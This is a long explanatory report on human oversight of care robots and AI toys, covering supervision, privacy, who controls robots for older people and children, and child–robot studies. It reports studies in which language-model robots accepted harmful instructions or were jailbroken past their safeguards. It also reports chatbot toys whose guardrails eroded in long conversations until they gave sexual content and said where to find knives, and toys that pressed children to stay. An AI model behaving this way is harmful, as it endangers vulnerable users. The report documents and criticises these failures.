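The formula never gives an answer below one, but sometimes a person cannot manage even one robot. In the 2006 Sago mine disaster in the United States, a single operator could not drive a rescue robot and keep track of its location at the same time, according to *Underground mine rescue robotic systems*.

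Fan-out also depends on what "working alone" means. If a robot that folds laundry could knock over a frail woman at any moment, and only a person could prevent it, then the time it can safely work alone is zero. Its supervisor can't oversee any other robots, so the fan-out is one. A company that instead calculates fan-out from how long the robot can fold laundry before making a mistake will employ too few supervisors to protect her.

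Supervisors often have other work. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) simulates a hospital worker who counts medicines while robots deliver them. For each delivery, the worker can let the robot go alone or steer it by remote control. A robot that goes alone has a 75 per cent chance of success, a figure the researchers set. Steering gives the worker more control but takes attention away from the counting, where a mistake might do more harm.

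### The stranger who steers the robot

Some home humanoids still rely on a remote operator, who needs to see the room, the objects in it and the people nearby to steer the robot well. A better view makes the robot safer but also shows a stranger more of someone's home.

When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that operators could connect to the robot only with the owner's approval. Owners could also put rooms off limits and have the software blur people in the picture.

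Each of these measures protects privacy but takes away some human control. An operator who sees a man only as a blur may not notice him wincing. If the bathroom is off limits, the robot cannot help someone who falls there. A woman who is unconscious cannot approve an operator's connection. She could agree in advance to emergency connections, but then someone else has to decide what counts as an emergency.

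In 2026, robot makers' publicity rarely explains who is in control. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten promotional videos from six makers on 28 October. Three, all from the American company Figure, were labelled as showing a robot acting autonomously, and a fourth was partly labelled. Five had no label, and Token Runner could not check the one from 1X because it had no captions. None indicated when a person was steering. A buyer who believes a robot works by itself has no reason to ask who might be looking through its cameras.

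Removing the operator would not fully restore privacy. Robots that use language models can continuously infer a household's habits and relationships from what they see and hear, according to *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of research on such robots. But a family can reasonably mind being watched by a stranger more than by a machine, especially while the robot is helping someone dress.

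Wang and colleagues note that several members of a household may be able to change a robot's settings, and that an abusive partner could misuse this access. Giving more people control over a robot makes it more likely that someone can stop it in an emergency, but it also lets more people use it to spy on whoever lives with it.

### Robots that accept harmful instructions

Many newer robots use language models to interpret requests and plan how to carry them out, which makes the robots much easier to direct. The *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* review warns that these models often make overtrust worse, and that their errors, such as misreading what someone wants in a risky task, can lead to hazardous actions.

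A robot may also interpret a harmful instruction correctly and still accept it. In a 2025 paper, Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues tested whether several leading language models were safe enough to run robots. The models accepted dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions, including some to take away people's mobility aids. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got three robotic systems run by language models, including a commercial robot dog, to accept harmful instructions that such systems are supposed to refuse.

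The models in both studies are now several generations old, and current ones may well refuse more instructions. But the results show a weakness in the idea that human control makes robots safe. If a visitor tells a robot to take away a woman's walking frame and the robot obeys, it is under human control but still puts her at risk. A safe robot would have to refuse some instructions, and it would have to treat the woman's request to stop differently from the visitor's instruction to take the frame.

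### Testing the supervisor before relying on one

Green argues that a rule requiring human supervision can do harm if people supervise badly. The argument concerns algorithms that governments use to make decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant before trial. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined from around the world, 20 restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

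Green argues that none of these approaches is well supported by evidence. A rule against purely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone approve everything. People with real discretion often override correct algorithmic advice and follow incorrect advice. Advocates of meaningful involvement want overseers to understand the system, but explanations can make people trust bad advice more.

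Human oversight may be useless, and Green argues that it also makes bad systems more acceptable. Officials who would otherwise reject an unreliable algorithm approve it because a person will check the results. Police in Detroit used a facial recognition system that their chief said was wrong 96 per cent of the time. After a false match led officers to arrest an innocent man, the chief blamed the investigators. Green argues that if a system needs frequent correction, its owners should improve it or stop using it.

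The same thing could happen with a lifting robot that misjudges one patient in fifty. A hospital would be unlikely to let it work alone, but might accept it if a nursing assistant supervised. If the assistant catches only a few of the mistakes, the hospital is relying on inadequate supervision to justify using a robot it would otherwise have rejected.

Green's evidence does not apply perfectly to robots. A judge may never learn whether a defendant would have committed a crime, but anyone can see a robot roll into a bed. Green also mentions child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Oversight evidently works in some settings, so it makes sense to find out which ones.

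Green proposes roughly this for public agencies. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that choice in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public should then be able to review the justification and reject it. The AI Act requires effective oversight, but Article 14 does not prescribe testing the people who will provide it.

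A hospital could run a trial that stages faults in a training ward, including some near the end of a long shift, and counts how many the staff catch before the robot would have hurt someone. Real faults are too rare for the hospital to wait for them. But it should not make the working robot fail more often to keep staff alert, because, as Bainbridge warns, the staff would stop trusting it. The trial should also compare a nurse working with the robot to a nurse working alone. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

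Trials could also show which designs help. Green points to promising results from asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion. A nurse, for example, would decide which patients are fit to be lifted before looking at the robot's list. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* suggests that a robot should automatically start asking for human confirmation after repeated errors. This would save the supervisor's attention for when the robot is doing badly, provided it can detect its own errors.

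A family cannot stage fifty faults at home, so the manufacturer of a home robot would have to run the trial. The participants would need to resemble the people who will supervise the robot, such as an 80-year-old man with stiff fingers or a daughter who checks her phone between meetings.

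## Who should decide when the user is a child or has dementia?

If an 80-year-old man wants a robot off and his daughter wants it on, a human is in control whichever of them prevails, so a requirement for human control doesn't resolve their disagreement. A manufacturer can test whether each of them is able to stop the robot, but the test can't show who should prevail.

### Users, carers, institutions and makers

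At least four parties may want control of a robot: its user, the user's parent or carer, the institution that owns it and the company that makes it. Suppose a care home has a robot that wakes residents at seven. One resident would rather sleep until nine. Her son prefers seven because he can ring her before work, and the home prefers it because the day shift has just started. The maker has already decided who, if anyone, can change the time.

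The maker's control is the easiest to overlook. Sparrow argues in *Robots in aged care* that letting other people's design choices shape older people's options is disrespectful. A resident can argue with a nurse about when to get up, but she can't change a robot's schedule if its maker didn't include a setting for it.

Carers and users also want different things. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, warn that helping older people and helping their carers may not be the same thing, and that a robot can make existing tensions worse. Carers disagree among themselves too. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, describe research on a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff worried about the person's dignity and wanted the robot to stop filming when asked, but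 caregivers thought watching was part of their job. The researchers responded with software that analyses the movement of a person's joints instead of storing pictures. This eases the conflict but doesn't help someone who wants no sensor in the bathroom.

Ownership of the robot seems a poor guide to who should decide, since a patient can refuse treatment even though the hospital owns the bed. Some people nevertheless think the owner should decide. In an online poll by Robohub, a robotics website, ownership influenced people's views on whether a care robot should obey its patient. When asked directly whether ownership should matter, people split evenly.

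### Best interests, or will and preferences?

International law treats children and adults differently on this question. Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions by institutions, courts and authorities. Article 5 requires states to respect parents' right to guide their children in a manner consistent with the child's "evolving capacities". A parent may therefore decide almost everything about a toddler's toy robot, but much less about a robot used by a fifteen-year-old.

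In 2021, the committee that monitors the convention applied it to digital technology in General Comment 25. The committee said parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and take account of the child's evolving capacities. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) notes that the comment covers AI but that governments need further guidance.

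For adults, the main text is Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, to which the EU is a party. It recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. For a woman with dementia, a friend might explain the robot in short sentences, at the time of day when she is most alert, and let her try it before she decides.

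The committee responsible for that convention goes further and wants countries to stop letting some adults make decisions in place of others. If nobody can find out what a person wants, despite real efforts, it says people should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on what they believe is good for her. Many countries have not gone that far. The law in England and Wales, for example, allows others to make a decision in a person's best interests if she cannot make that decision herself.

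Neither approach lets a diagnosis alone determine who decides. A woman with dementia may be able to decide whether a robot can enter her bedroom but unable to weigh up a contract about her data. The committee's approach is hardest to apply when someone's wishes conflict, as with a man who says every afternoon that he wants to be safe but tries every night to walk out into the snow.

When a person with dementia can't give informed consent to research, a legal representative may do so, but the researcher also seeks the person's own assent. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to respect a refusal from someone who cannot consent. Good practice is to keep checking for assent, because the person's wishes may change. If a son has signed the form but his mother pushes the robot seal away whenever it arrives, she is refusing. Care homes could adopt the same practice outside research,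 though a person would have to watch for refusals, as a robot might well register a push as stroking.

### An older woman refuses her medicine

Suppose a robot brings a 79-year-old woman her evening blood pressure tablet. Her mind is clear, and she says no.

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, would leave the decision to the older user. They list six values that a home robot should promote: self-determination (which they call autonomy), independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, they normally put self-determination first. They argue that people let a forgetful or unsteady 45-year-old make his own mistakes, so age alone is no reason to stop an older woman from doing the same. A sensor that detects an untaken tablet should therefore alert her rather than a remote carer. She should also be able to switch off the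 robot's prompts to use a walking frame, even if that leaves her bruised for a week.

They make an exception for grave harm. A robot should refuse to drop someone from a balcony, because it can't normally tell whether the person has made a competent choice.

One objection is that other people bear the consequences. If the woman has a stroke, her daughter may have to give up work to look after her. Sorell and Draper reply that the burden of proof is generally on carers who want to overrule an older person. But they are discussing people with moderate physical disabilities and nearly intact minds, so they avoid the cases in which carers sacrifice most.

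Someone who puts safety first would ask which drug it is. Missing one blood pressure tablet usually does little harm, while missing several doses of an epilepsy drug could be fatal. Even so, a doctor is not allowed to force tablets on a competent adult, and a robot should not have more power than a doctor. Concern for her safety can justify, at most, asking her again or telling somebody.

It is harder to decide whether the robot may tell somebody else what the user is doing. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, report on 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, Britain and France, with 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 37 professionals. The groups discussed the case of Marie, a 78-year-old with leg ulcers who ignores her robot's suggestions to walk and tells the nurse that she is moving more. Most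 of the older participants wanted the user to remain in control, and they liked reminders as long as the robot didn't nag. But some also thought that anyone who had agreed to have a robot should cooperate with it, and informal carers thought the robot should share information with professionals.

The same groups considered Louis, who often falls and doesn't want his robot to alert anyone. The predominant view was that the robot should call for help even if he objected, at least if he couldn't get up. So people who defend a user's right to refuse may still not let him keep a fall secret.

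HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, an online guide to values in robot design, concludes that robots should never physically force people to do anything. It cites a survey about patients who refuse medicine, which analysed answers from 223 people in the United States. They judged what a robot should be allowed to do if refusing would lead to one of eight conditions. They broadly agreed that the robot could repeat the request and must never restrain the patient. For the three most severe conditions, they also accepted that it could record the refusal and inform a doctor or a trusted person. They disagreed about whether it could inform anyone when the condition was milder, which is probably the more common situation.

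A robot may also be bad at judging when to ask again. Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed and held discussions with 23 people at a nursing home, five of them residents, about a robot that would take residents to therapy. Everyone accepted that a resident could refuse to go, but only the non-residents stressed that the robot should try to persuade them first. One relative said that it "should motivate but not decide". A therapist said that staff try at least twice but have to sense whether someone is wavering or has made up their mind, and doubted that a robot could do this. If a robot can't tell the difference, it should stop asking sooner than a therapist would.

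The robot should therefore ask the woman once more, offer to come back later and tell only the people she has agreed it may tell. For example, she might have agreed that it will tell the nurse if she misses two heart tablets in a row. She should be able to cancel that agreement, because otherwise her decision last spring would overrule the one she makes today.

If she has dementia, someone needs to find out why she is refusing. The tablet may be hard to swallow, or she may think she has already taken it, and she may be right. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) points out that a record of access to medicine is not proof that anyone swallowed it. The study tested a system (not a robot) that recorded doses after the user confirmed them, automatically with an undo option, or fully automatically. The 53 participants found the fully automatic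 version less disruptive, but rated it lower for trust, dignity and control. But an undo button is little use to someone who can't remember what happened, so another person has to check.

Under a best-interests rule, a clinician might then decide that she needs the drug. Under the committee's reading of Article 12, the clinician would have to consider what she would have wanted, including whether she always disliked tablets. In both cases, a human has to decide and take responsibility for how she gets the drug, and a robot should not hide it in her soup on its own initiative.

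A robot that refuses a command raises a different issue from one that insists. *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) discusses challenges to the assumption that a good assistive robot always obeys. Guide dogs, for instance, learn to refuse a command to walk into traffic. If the woman asks for a second dose an hour after the first, a robot that keeps its drawer shut interferes with her much less than one that pushes a tablet at her mouth. But refusing can be dangerous. Some older people in the focus groups feared that Marie would become dehydrated if her robot refused to bring her water so that she would walk to the kitchen.

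### A man with dementia wants to go out at night

At two in the morning, an 84-year-old man with dementia puts on his coat and goes to the front door, but his robot stands in the way.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey are the best-known critics of robots that restrain people. *Granny and the robots* begins with measures that seem harmless, such as a robot turning off a cooker that someone has left on. The same robot could gently stop a woman from climbing on a chair, and then take fattening food away from her because obesity is dangerous too. They call this a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". Using a robot or smart home to keep someone indoors could amount to imprisonment without trial.

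The Sharkeys' argument rests partly on what robots can't recognise. It seems right for a robot to stop someone who is about to step in front of a lorry, but only if its sensors can reliably recognise that danger. They also argue that safety alone cannot justify restraint. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) points out that a straitjacket and a padded room would keep almost anyone physically safe. A carer should not leap on an older person for opening a drawer of kitchen knives, although that might be appropriate if the person were severely suicidal. A robot that can recognise knives but has no information about the person can't tell these cases apart.

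Self-determination gives a clear answer only if the man understands what he is doing. If he can't sleep and wants a walk, the robot should move aside, as it would for a younger man. If he doesn't know where he lives or that it is winter, Sorell and Draper's argument doesn't cover him.

A best-interests approach would allow someone to stop a man with dementia from going outside if the danger were serious and nothing less restrictive would work. He would be in danger on an icy road in slippers, but not in an enclosed garden in June. Supported decision-making starts from what he is trying to do. He may be looking for the toilet, in which case opening the door would not help. Or he may have been a baker for forty years and think he is late for work, in which case a cup of tea and a conversation about bread might satisfy him.

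The Sharkeys describe with approval a real smart home that did much of this without a robot. Its designers studied the habits of one man with dementia and consulted his daughter and care workers. When he got out of bed at night, the toilet light came on and a voice suggested that he go there. If he approached the front door, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted staff in the building. He became more continent and slept better. The recording may have misled him into thinking his daughter was there, but he could still open the door.

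All three approaches therefore support a robot that asks him where he is going, offers help and calls someone, and none supports blocking the door as the first response. A robot in the doorway is also a hazard, because he might fall while pushing past it or be unable to escape a fire.

The approaches lead to different decisions when he ignores the robot and nobody can get there in time. A best-interests approach might then justify locking the door, while the committee's reading of Article 12 makes that much harder to defend. Anyone who chooses a lock should need legal authority, a fire plan and a date for reviewing the decision. He may need a person in the house at night, and the family or the local authority may have bought the robot to avoid paying for one.

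He might have agreed to the lock years earlier, when he understood what it meant. That agreement is good evidence of what he values, but his distress at the door still matters. A carer who sees him hammering on the door every night should reconsider the decision.

Staff can still have good reasons to put safety first. Some residents in Zhong and Schmiedel's study wanted to go back to their rooms alone after therapy, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. A caregiver replied that some residents can't assess the danger and that staff might be unable to find them afterwards. A robot that followed at a distance would protect them better than one that did nothing, but it would take away the privacy of walking alone.

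### A parent listens to a child's toy

A girl of seven talks to a soft toy in bed. Her father opens an app and reads everything she said.

The app gives a father a complete, searchable record of his daughter's conversations with the toy. He could argue that parents are responsible for their children and have always listened at bedroom doors, but a parent at a door hears only a few minutes and forgets most of it. Whether reading the record is in her best interests depends on why he does it. He has a good reason if he wants to check that the toy isn't giving dangerous advice, but not if he wants to find out what she thinks of his new girlfriend.

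The principle of children's evolving capacities suggests that a parent's access to a child's conversations with a robot toy should shrink as the child grows. A parent can reasonably hear every conversation a three-year-old has with the toy, since a child that age can't judge its answers or understand much about privacy. A seven-year-old should know that the parent can listen, and should be able to have some conversations that the parent doesn't hear. If the child still talks to the toy at thirteen, the parent should probably get no more than a warning of serious danger.

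In *Toys That Listen* (2017), Emily McReynolds and colleagues interviewed parents and children who had played with internet-connected toys, and found that the children often didn't know that others might hear what they said. A child who doesn't know this can't object to being overheard. A small light on the toy would not be enough for a seven-year-old unless someone explained what it meant.

Giving parents full access could be disastrous if a girl tells her toy that her father hurts her, because the app would deliver her words to him. General Comment 25 warns that careless monitoring can prevent children from reaching a helpline. But if the toy never passes on what she says, she is left without help. The maker needs to consult child protection workers and decide in advance what the toy will do. At the least, the toy could keep the conversation out of the app and encourage her to talk to another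 adult she trusts.

The company may also have the recordings. If so, turning off the father's access still doesn't protect the girl from the company, which has a weaker claim to listen than he does. A child's bed is a very private place, and in its 2017 resolution the European Parliament asked for special attention to robots that threaten confidentiality because they are in private places and can send out sensitive data.

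A reasonable default for a seven-year-old would let her father test the toy himself and receive warnings about dangerous replies, but not read every conversation. Even the toy's replies alone would reveal much of what she had said. The company should delete the recordings soon afterwards.

### Settling disputes before the robot arrives

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe developed a method called care-centred value-sensitive design to help designers consider such conflicts early. It draws on the ethics of care, which judges an action partly by how it affects the relationship between the people who give and receive care. Zhong and Schmiedel list five components of the framework behind it. Applied to the man at the door, they work roughly like this:

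1. Describe the context. A flat with night staff downstairs is very different from a farmhouse.
2. Describe the practice. Designers find out what a good carer does now when he gets up at night.
3. Identify the people involved, including the man, his daughter, the night staff and perhaps a neighbour.
4. Decide what type of robot it will be. It might replace the carer at the door or help the carer get there sooner.
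5. Examine how four values appear in the practice: attentiveness to his needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence in doing so, and reciprocity, which is his part in the relationship.

Designers can then compare care with and without the robot. A robot that blocks the door detects that he is moving but not why. It also removes reciprocity, because nothing he says or does changes how it responds. A robot that wakes a carer instead could improve attentiveness and leave the rest of the relationship intact.

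This helps identify bad designs, but it doesn't provide a rule for when the man and his daughter still disagree. People also interpret the values differently. Residents in Zhong and Schmiedel's study associated respect with letting them assert their rights, while two relatives thought a respectful robot should politely show some authority. Designers who consulted only the relatives would build a bossier robot and could sincerely call it respectful.

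For children, the latest general guidance is UNICEF Innocenti's *Guidance on AI and Children* (December 2025). It sets out ten requirements for governments and companies, based on the Convention on the Rights of the Child. They cover regulation, safety, privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and accountability, responsible practice, best interests and well-being, inclusion, skills, and an enabling environment.

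Safety and privacy are both on that list, and they conflict in the case of the listening father. The best-interests requirement means a company should consider which serves the child better, and the transparency requirement suggests telling her who can listen. The guidance isn't binding on companies. UNICEF asked governments and companies to pilot an earlier draft and publish what did and didn't work. It later produced guides for parents and teenagers and a planning tool for developers.

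The inclusion requirement may be the most useful to a toy maker, because it calls for inclusion "of and for children". Before the toy goes on sale, the company could show the app to some seven-year-olds and ask what they would want a parent to see.

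## What happens when children play and learn with robots?

Experiments suggest that robots can influence the answers of children aged about seven, even when the right answer is obvious. This influence may help a robot teach vocabulary, but it also makes it harder for a child to notice when the robot is wrong. A company that asks seven-year-olds who should hear their conversations with a toy can't rely on their answers if the toy can influence them.

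### Agreeing with a robot that is wrong

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted a well-known experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. The participant has the easy task of saying which of three lines is as long as a fourth. But the others at the table answer first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all give the same wrong answer because the experimenter has told them to.

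In the new version, 60 adults took the test alone, with three people or with three NAO robots. The robots blinked, fidgeted and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. Adults made more mistakes when they were with other people, and 83 per cent of those mistakes matched the group's answer. Adults with robots did no worse than adults who were alone.

The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school near Plymouth. The children scored 87 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the robots, according to the University of Plymouth. When the robots were wrong, 74 per cent of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answers. The children still got most answers right, so they copied the robots in roughly one answer in five. They did no worse in the rounds where the robots were right, so distraction alone probably does not explain the lower score.

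The experiment had no comparison group of children who sat with other children, so it can't show whether robots influence children more than classmates do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who treated the robots as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues reply that most robots belong to someone and could carry their owner's authority outside the laboratory too. For example, a child may well assume that a robot her teacher brought into the classroom gives correct answers.

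Younger children don't trust robots blindly. Rebecca Stower, Arvid Kappas and Kristyn Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a person naming objects. When both had been reliable, the children preferred to learn new names from the robot. When one had made mistakes, they tended to favour the other, although the older children were more willing to trust the person. Children can therefore take a robot's errors into account when they recognise them, such as when it calls a plate a spoon, but not when a toy is wrong about something they don't know.

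Even children who notice a robot's mistake may not mention it. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, had a robot compliment children on their orange shoes when their shoes were not orange. All the children remembered the mistake afterwards, but 58 per cent had not corrected it. When the researchers asked why, many said they had wanted to be polite or had found the situation awkward. One child had only just met the robot and didn't want to embarrass it.

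### Feelings, fairness and secrets

The experiment that included the mistake about the shoes was mainly about whether children think a robot can be wronged. Ninety children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot from Japan. It showed them an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. Then an experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn and told it to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair, that it was scared of the dark and that it would be all by itself. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

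In interviews immediately afterwards, 54 per cent of the children said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet. Almost all (98 per cent) said the same about a person, and none said it about a broom. The table shows the percentage of each age group who agreed with several statements.

| Statement | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 |
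| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 |
| A person can't own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 |

Most of the children therefore did not think of Robovie as a person. They thought people could hurt its feelings but could also own it. When asked whether it was alive, 38 per cent would not say yes or no, and one child described it as "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues suggest that such robots may come to form a new category between people and things.

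These answers need cautious interpretation, because the children had just watched a robot plead and an adult then questioned them about it for 50 minutes. The children met Robovie in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*. No robot could have behaved that way by itself then, so a hidden person controlled it, but 81 per cent of the children rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was in control. A toy with a language model can now make a similar speech without any help, which makes the experiment more relevant than when it was carried out.

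Cindy Bethel, Matthew Stevenson and Brian Scassellati (2011) tested whether preschool children would actually tell a robot a secret. They gave the children a secret to keep, then had either a NAO robot or an adult try to get it out of them. The children were about as likely to tell the robot as the adult, and needed similar prompting.

This willingness to talk could help children who are in trouble. At the University of Cambridge, Nida Itrat Abbasi and colleagues (2022) had a NAO robot ask 28 children aged 8 to 13 about their wellbeing. The robot's questionnaire was more likely to reveal possible problems than forms that the children or their parents filled in. But the study was supervised, and someone trained was there to act on what the children said. When a child confides in a toy at home, what they say may go to a company's computer without any person hearing it.

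Researchers have only begun to observe young children with toys that run on language models. Emily Goodacre, Jenny Gibson and colleagues at Cambridge reported in 2026 on a small group of children playing with Gabbo, Curio's soft talking toy. Gabbo often misunderstood the children and was poor at pretend play. When one child said they loved it, the toy replied with a reminder to follow the guidelines. This was presumably a safeguard, but it could well have felt like a rejection to a small child. A loving answer might have encouraged the child to believe the toy had feelings, so it is not obvious what the toy should have said.

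### Learning with a robot

There is better evidence for robots as teachers than for talking toys. *Social robots for education* (2018), by Tony Belpaeme and colleagues, reviewed 101 papers. On average, robots improved learning by 0.70 standard deviations and outcomes such as motivation by 0.59. The learning gain means that the average child taught with a robot does better than about 76 per cent of the comparison group. The review concluded that robots had matched human tutors on restricted tasks, largely because of their physical presence.

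However, most of these studies were small and short, and they did not all compare the robot with the same thing. A robot may look impressive compared with no extra teaching, but much less so compared with a cheap tablet. In the best test of this, Paul Vogt and colleagues (2019) taught English words to 194 Dutch children aged about five over seven lessons. Some had a NAO robot and a tablet, while others had only the tablet. The children learned the words and still remembered many of them a few weeks later, but those with the robot did no better than those with only the tablet.

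Later reviews have found average effects of a similar size to Belpaeme's. A meta-analysis of 17 studies by Kai Wang, Guo-Yuan Sang and colleagues (2023) put the effect of educational robots, a broader category than social robots, at 0.57. But an average of small studies can hide how little the robot itself adds. A school considering robots should give more weight to Vogt's result, because the school's alternative is usually a tablet or a teaching assistant rather than no teaching at all.

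Children can also lose interest in a robot once the novelty wears off. In an early field trial by Takayuki Kanda and colleagues (2004), two English-speaking robots spent two weeks in a Japanese primary school. Children crowded round them at first, but most lost interest after the first week. Those who kept talking to the robots improved their English, though they may have been the keener pupils. A toy with a language model can say much more than those robots could, so it might hold children's attention for longer. That would help if the toy teaches well, but would be a drawback if it teaches badly or keeps children from their friends.

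In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a highly critical report on AI toys, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) accept that chatbots could give children personal help with learning. They cite a study in which a chatbot improved results in primary school English classes. But they point out that researchers recommend systems built for particular educational goals, whereas the toys on sale use general-purpose chatbots. A good result from a vocabulary program is therefore little evidence that children will learn from a teddy bear that will discuss anything.

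### Therapy for autistic children

Therapists have used robots with autistic children for more than 20 years, often to help them practise taking turns, imitating and looking where someone else is looking. One reason is that a robot can repeat the same simple gesture dozens of times, which may be easier to follow than a person's changing face and voice.

Athanasia Kouroupa and colleagues (2022) pooled seven randomised trials and found that robots improved children's social skills by 0.35 standard deviations, which would put the average child in the robot group ahead of about 64 per cent of children in the comparison group. They found no reliable benefit for emotional or motor skills, but they could easily have missed one because only two trials had measured emotional skills and three had measured motor skills.

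The most thorough recent evidence comes from two trials that Daniel David and colleagues published in 2025. In the first, 69 children, aged 4.4 on average, had 12 sessions in a clinic, with or without a robot. Both groups made similar progress, but the children with the robot were more engaged. In the second, 63 slightly older children had five sessions with a simpler robot system designed for schools and homes. The results were again equivalent to those of standard treatment.

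Equivalent results are good news if robots make therapy cheaper or easier to get, but not if a clinic hoped for better results than its therapists already achieve. The robots worked under what the researchers call supervised autonomy, with a therapist in charge. The trials therefore support therapists using robots, but do not show that a parent can leave an autistic child alone with one.

It is less clear how long the benefits last. Iris van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues (2022) followed 73 autistic children aged three to eight for three months after a 20-week course of treatment. At the end of that period, the children whose therapists had used a robot did best on some measures but not all. Three months is a short follow-up for a lifelong condition, and the skills are of little use unless the children can use them with other people.

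Brian Scassellati and colleagues (2018) put robots in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month, where each child played social games for half an hour a day with a carer present. The children became better at sharing attention with adults, even when the robot wasn't there. But the study had no comparison group, so the daily half hour with a carer may have helped as much as the robot did.

### Testing toys that run on chatbots

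In classrooms and clinics, an adult usually chooses what the robot will teach and stays nearby. A talking toy goes home with the child, and its language model can generate an answer to almost any question, so its maker has to rely on guardrails, which are instructions and filters that steer the model away from unsuitable subjects.

The best-known tests come from the education fund of the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation. For their 2025 report, Murray and colleagues bought four toys: Curio's Grok, a soft rocket for ages 3 to 12; FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma; Miko 3, a small robot on wheels for ages 5 to 10; and Robot MINI. They couldn't test Robot MINI properly because it kept losing its internet connection.

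The testers began with short conversations in which they asked where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and raised subjects such as drugs, sex and religion. Grok and Miko 3, both set for a five-year-old, usually changed the subject or suggested asking a grown-up. But Grok said where to look for plastic bags, and Miko 3 gave likely places for bags and matches. Kumma was less cautious and said where to find knives, pills and matches, often while advising the child to ask an adult.

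The testers then talked to the toys for ten minutes to an hour, approaching adult subjects gradually. Kumma, which was using OpenAI's GPT-4o model, discussed sex in explicit detail and introduced ideas the testers had not mentioned. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is probably because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so the more unsuitable material the conversation contains, the more likely another unsuitable reply becomes.

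Miko 3 avoided this problem partly because it had almost no memory. When a tester told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what it was, he got no answer. The lack of memory made the robot duller company but kept conversations from drifting. A manufacturer that wants its toy to remember a child's dog and best friend has to find another way to keep long conversations safe.

Some of the toys also discouraged testers from leaving. When a tester said he was leaving, Miko 3 replied, "No, I’ll stay with you as long as you want me to." When a tester wanted to go and play with friends, Miko 3 started a nursery rhyme video. Grok sometimes suggested another game. Adults can ignore such responses, but 88 per cent of the children in the Robovie experiment agreed with the robot when it complained that stopping its game was unfair. A child of five might find it hard to walk away from a toy that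 seems sad, but the PIRG testers were adults, so they could not test this.

The American non-profit Common Sense Media tested the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. Its report, *AI Toys* (2026), rated the overall risk "unacceptable", partly because of features that create emotional attachment. The group advised keeping the toys away from children under five and using "extreme caution" up to 13, according to Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

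PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, with mixed results, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The guardrails on GoLabs' AI panda and Alilo's AI bunny weakened as conversations went on, and both toys gave sexually explicit answers. The panda also listed ten places to look for knives. The bunny, sold for children as young as three, had failed in the same way a year earlier, and Alilo had then promised a rigorous review. A robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher even in a mode meant to prevent this.

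Kumma had improved a great deal, however, and now cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that Miko 3 protested less when testers ended a conversation, and that parents could turn off its chatbot altogether. Makers can evidently fix much of what the testers found, at least when someone publishes the findings.

### What the makers and shops did

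After the 2025 report, FoloToy suspended sales of all its products while it changed the software, and OpenAI cut off the company's access, according to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. Kumma was back on sale within weeks. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG retested the toy in December and found that it no longer explained how to light matches.

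OpenAI's action worked because the company could identify the customer. In many cases, the model's supplier may know little about the toy. In March 2026, PIRG found more than 20 toys that used ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not consider suitable for young children. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG's researchers built imitation teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms, each in under 15 minutes and with little vetting. A small firm can therefore launch an AI toy without staff who understand how the model fails.

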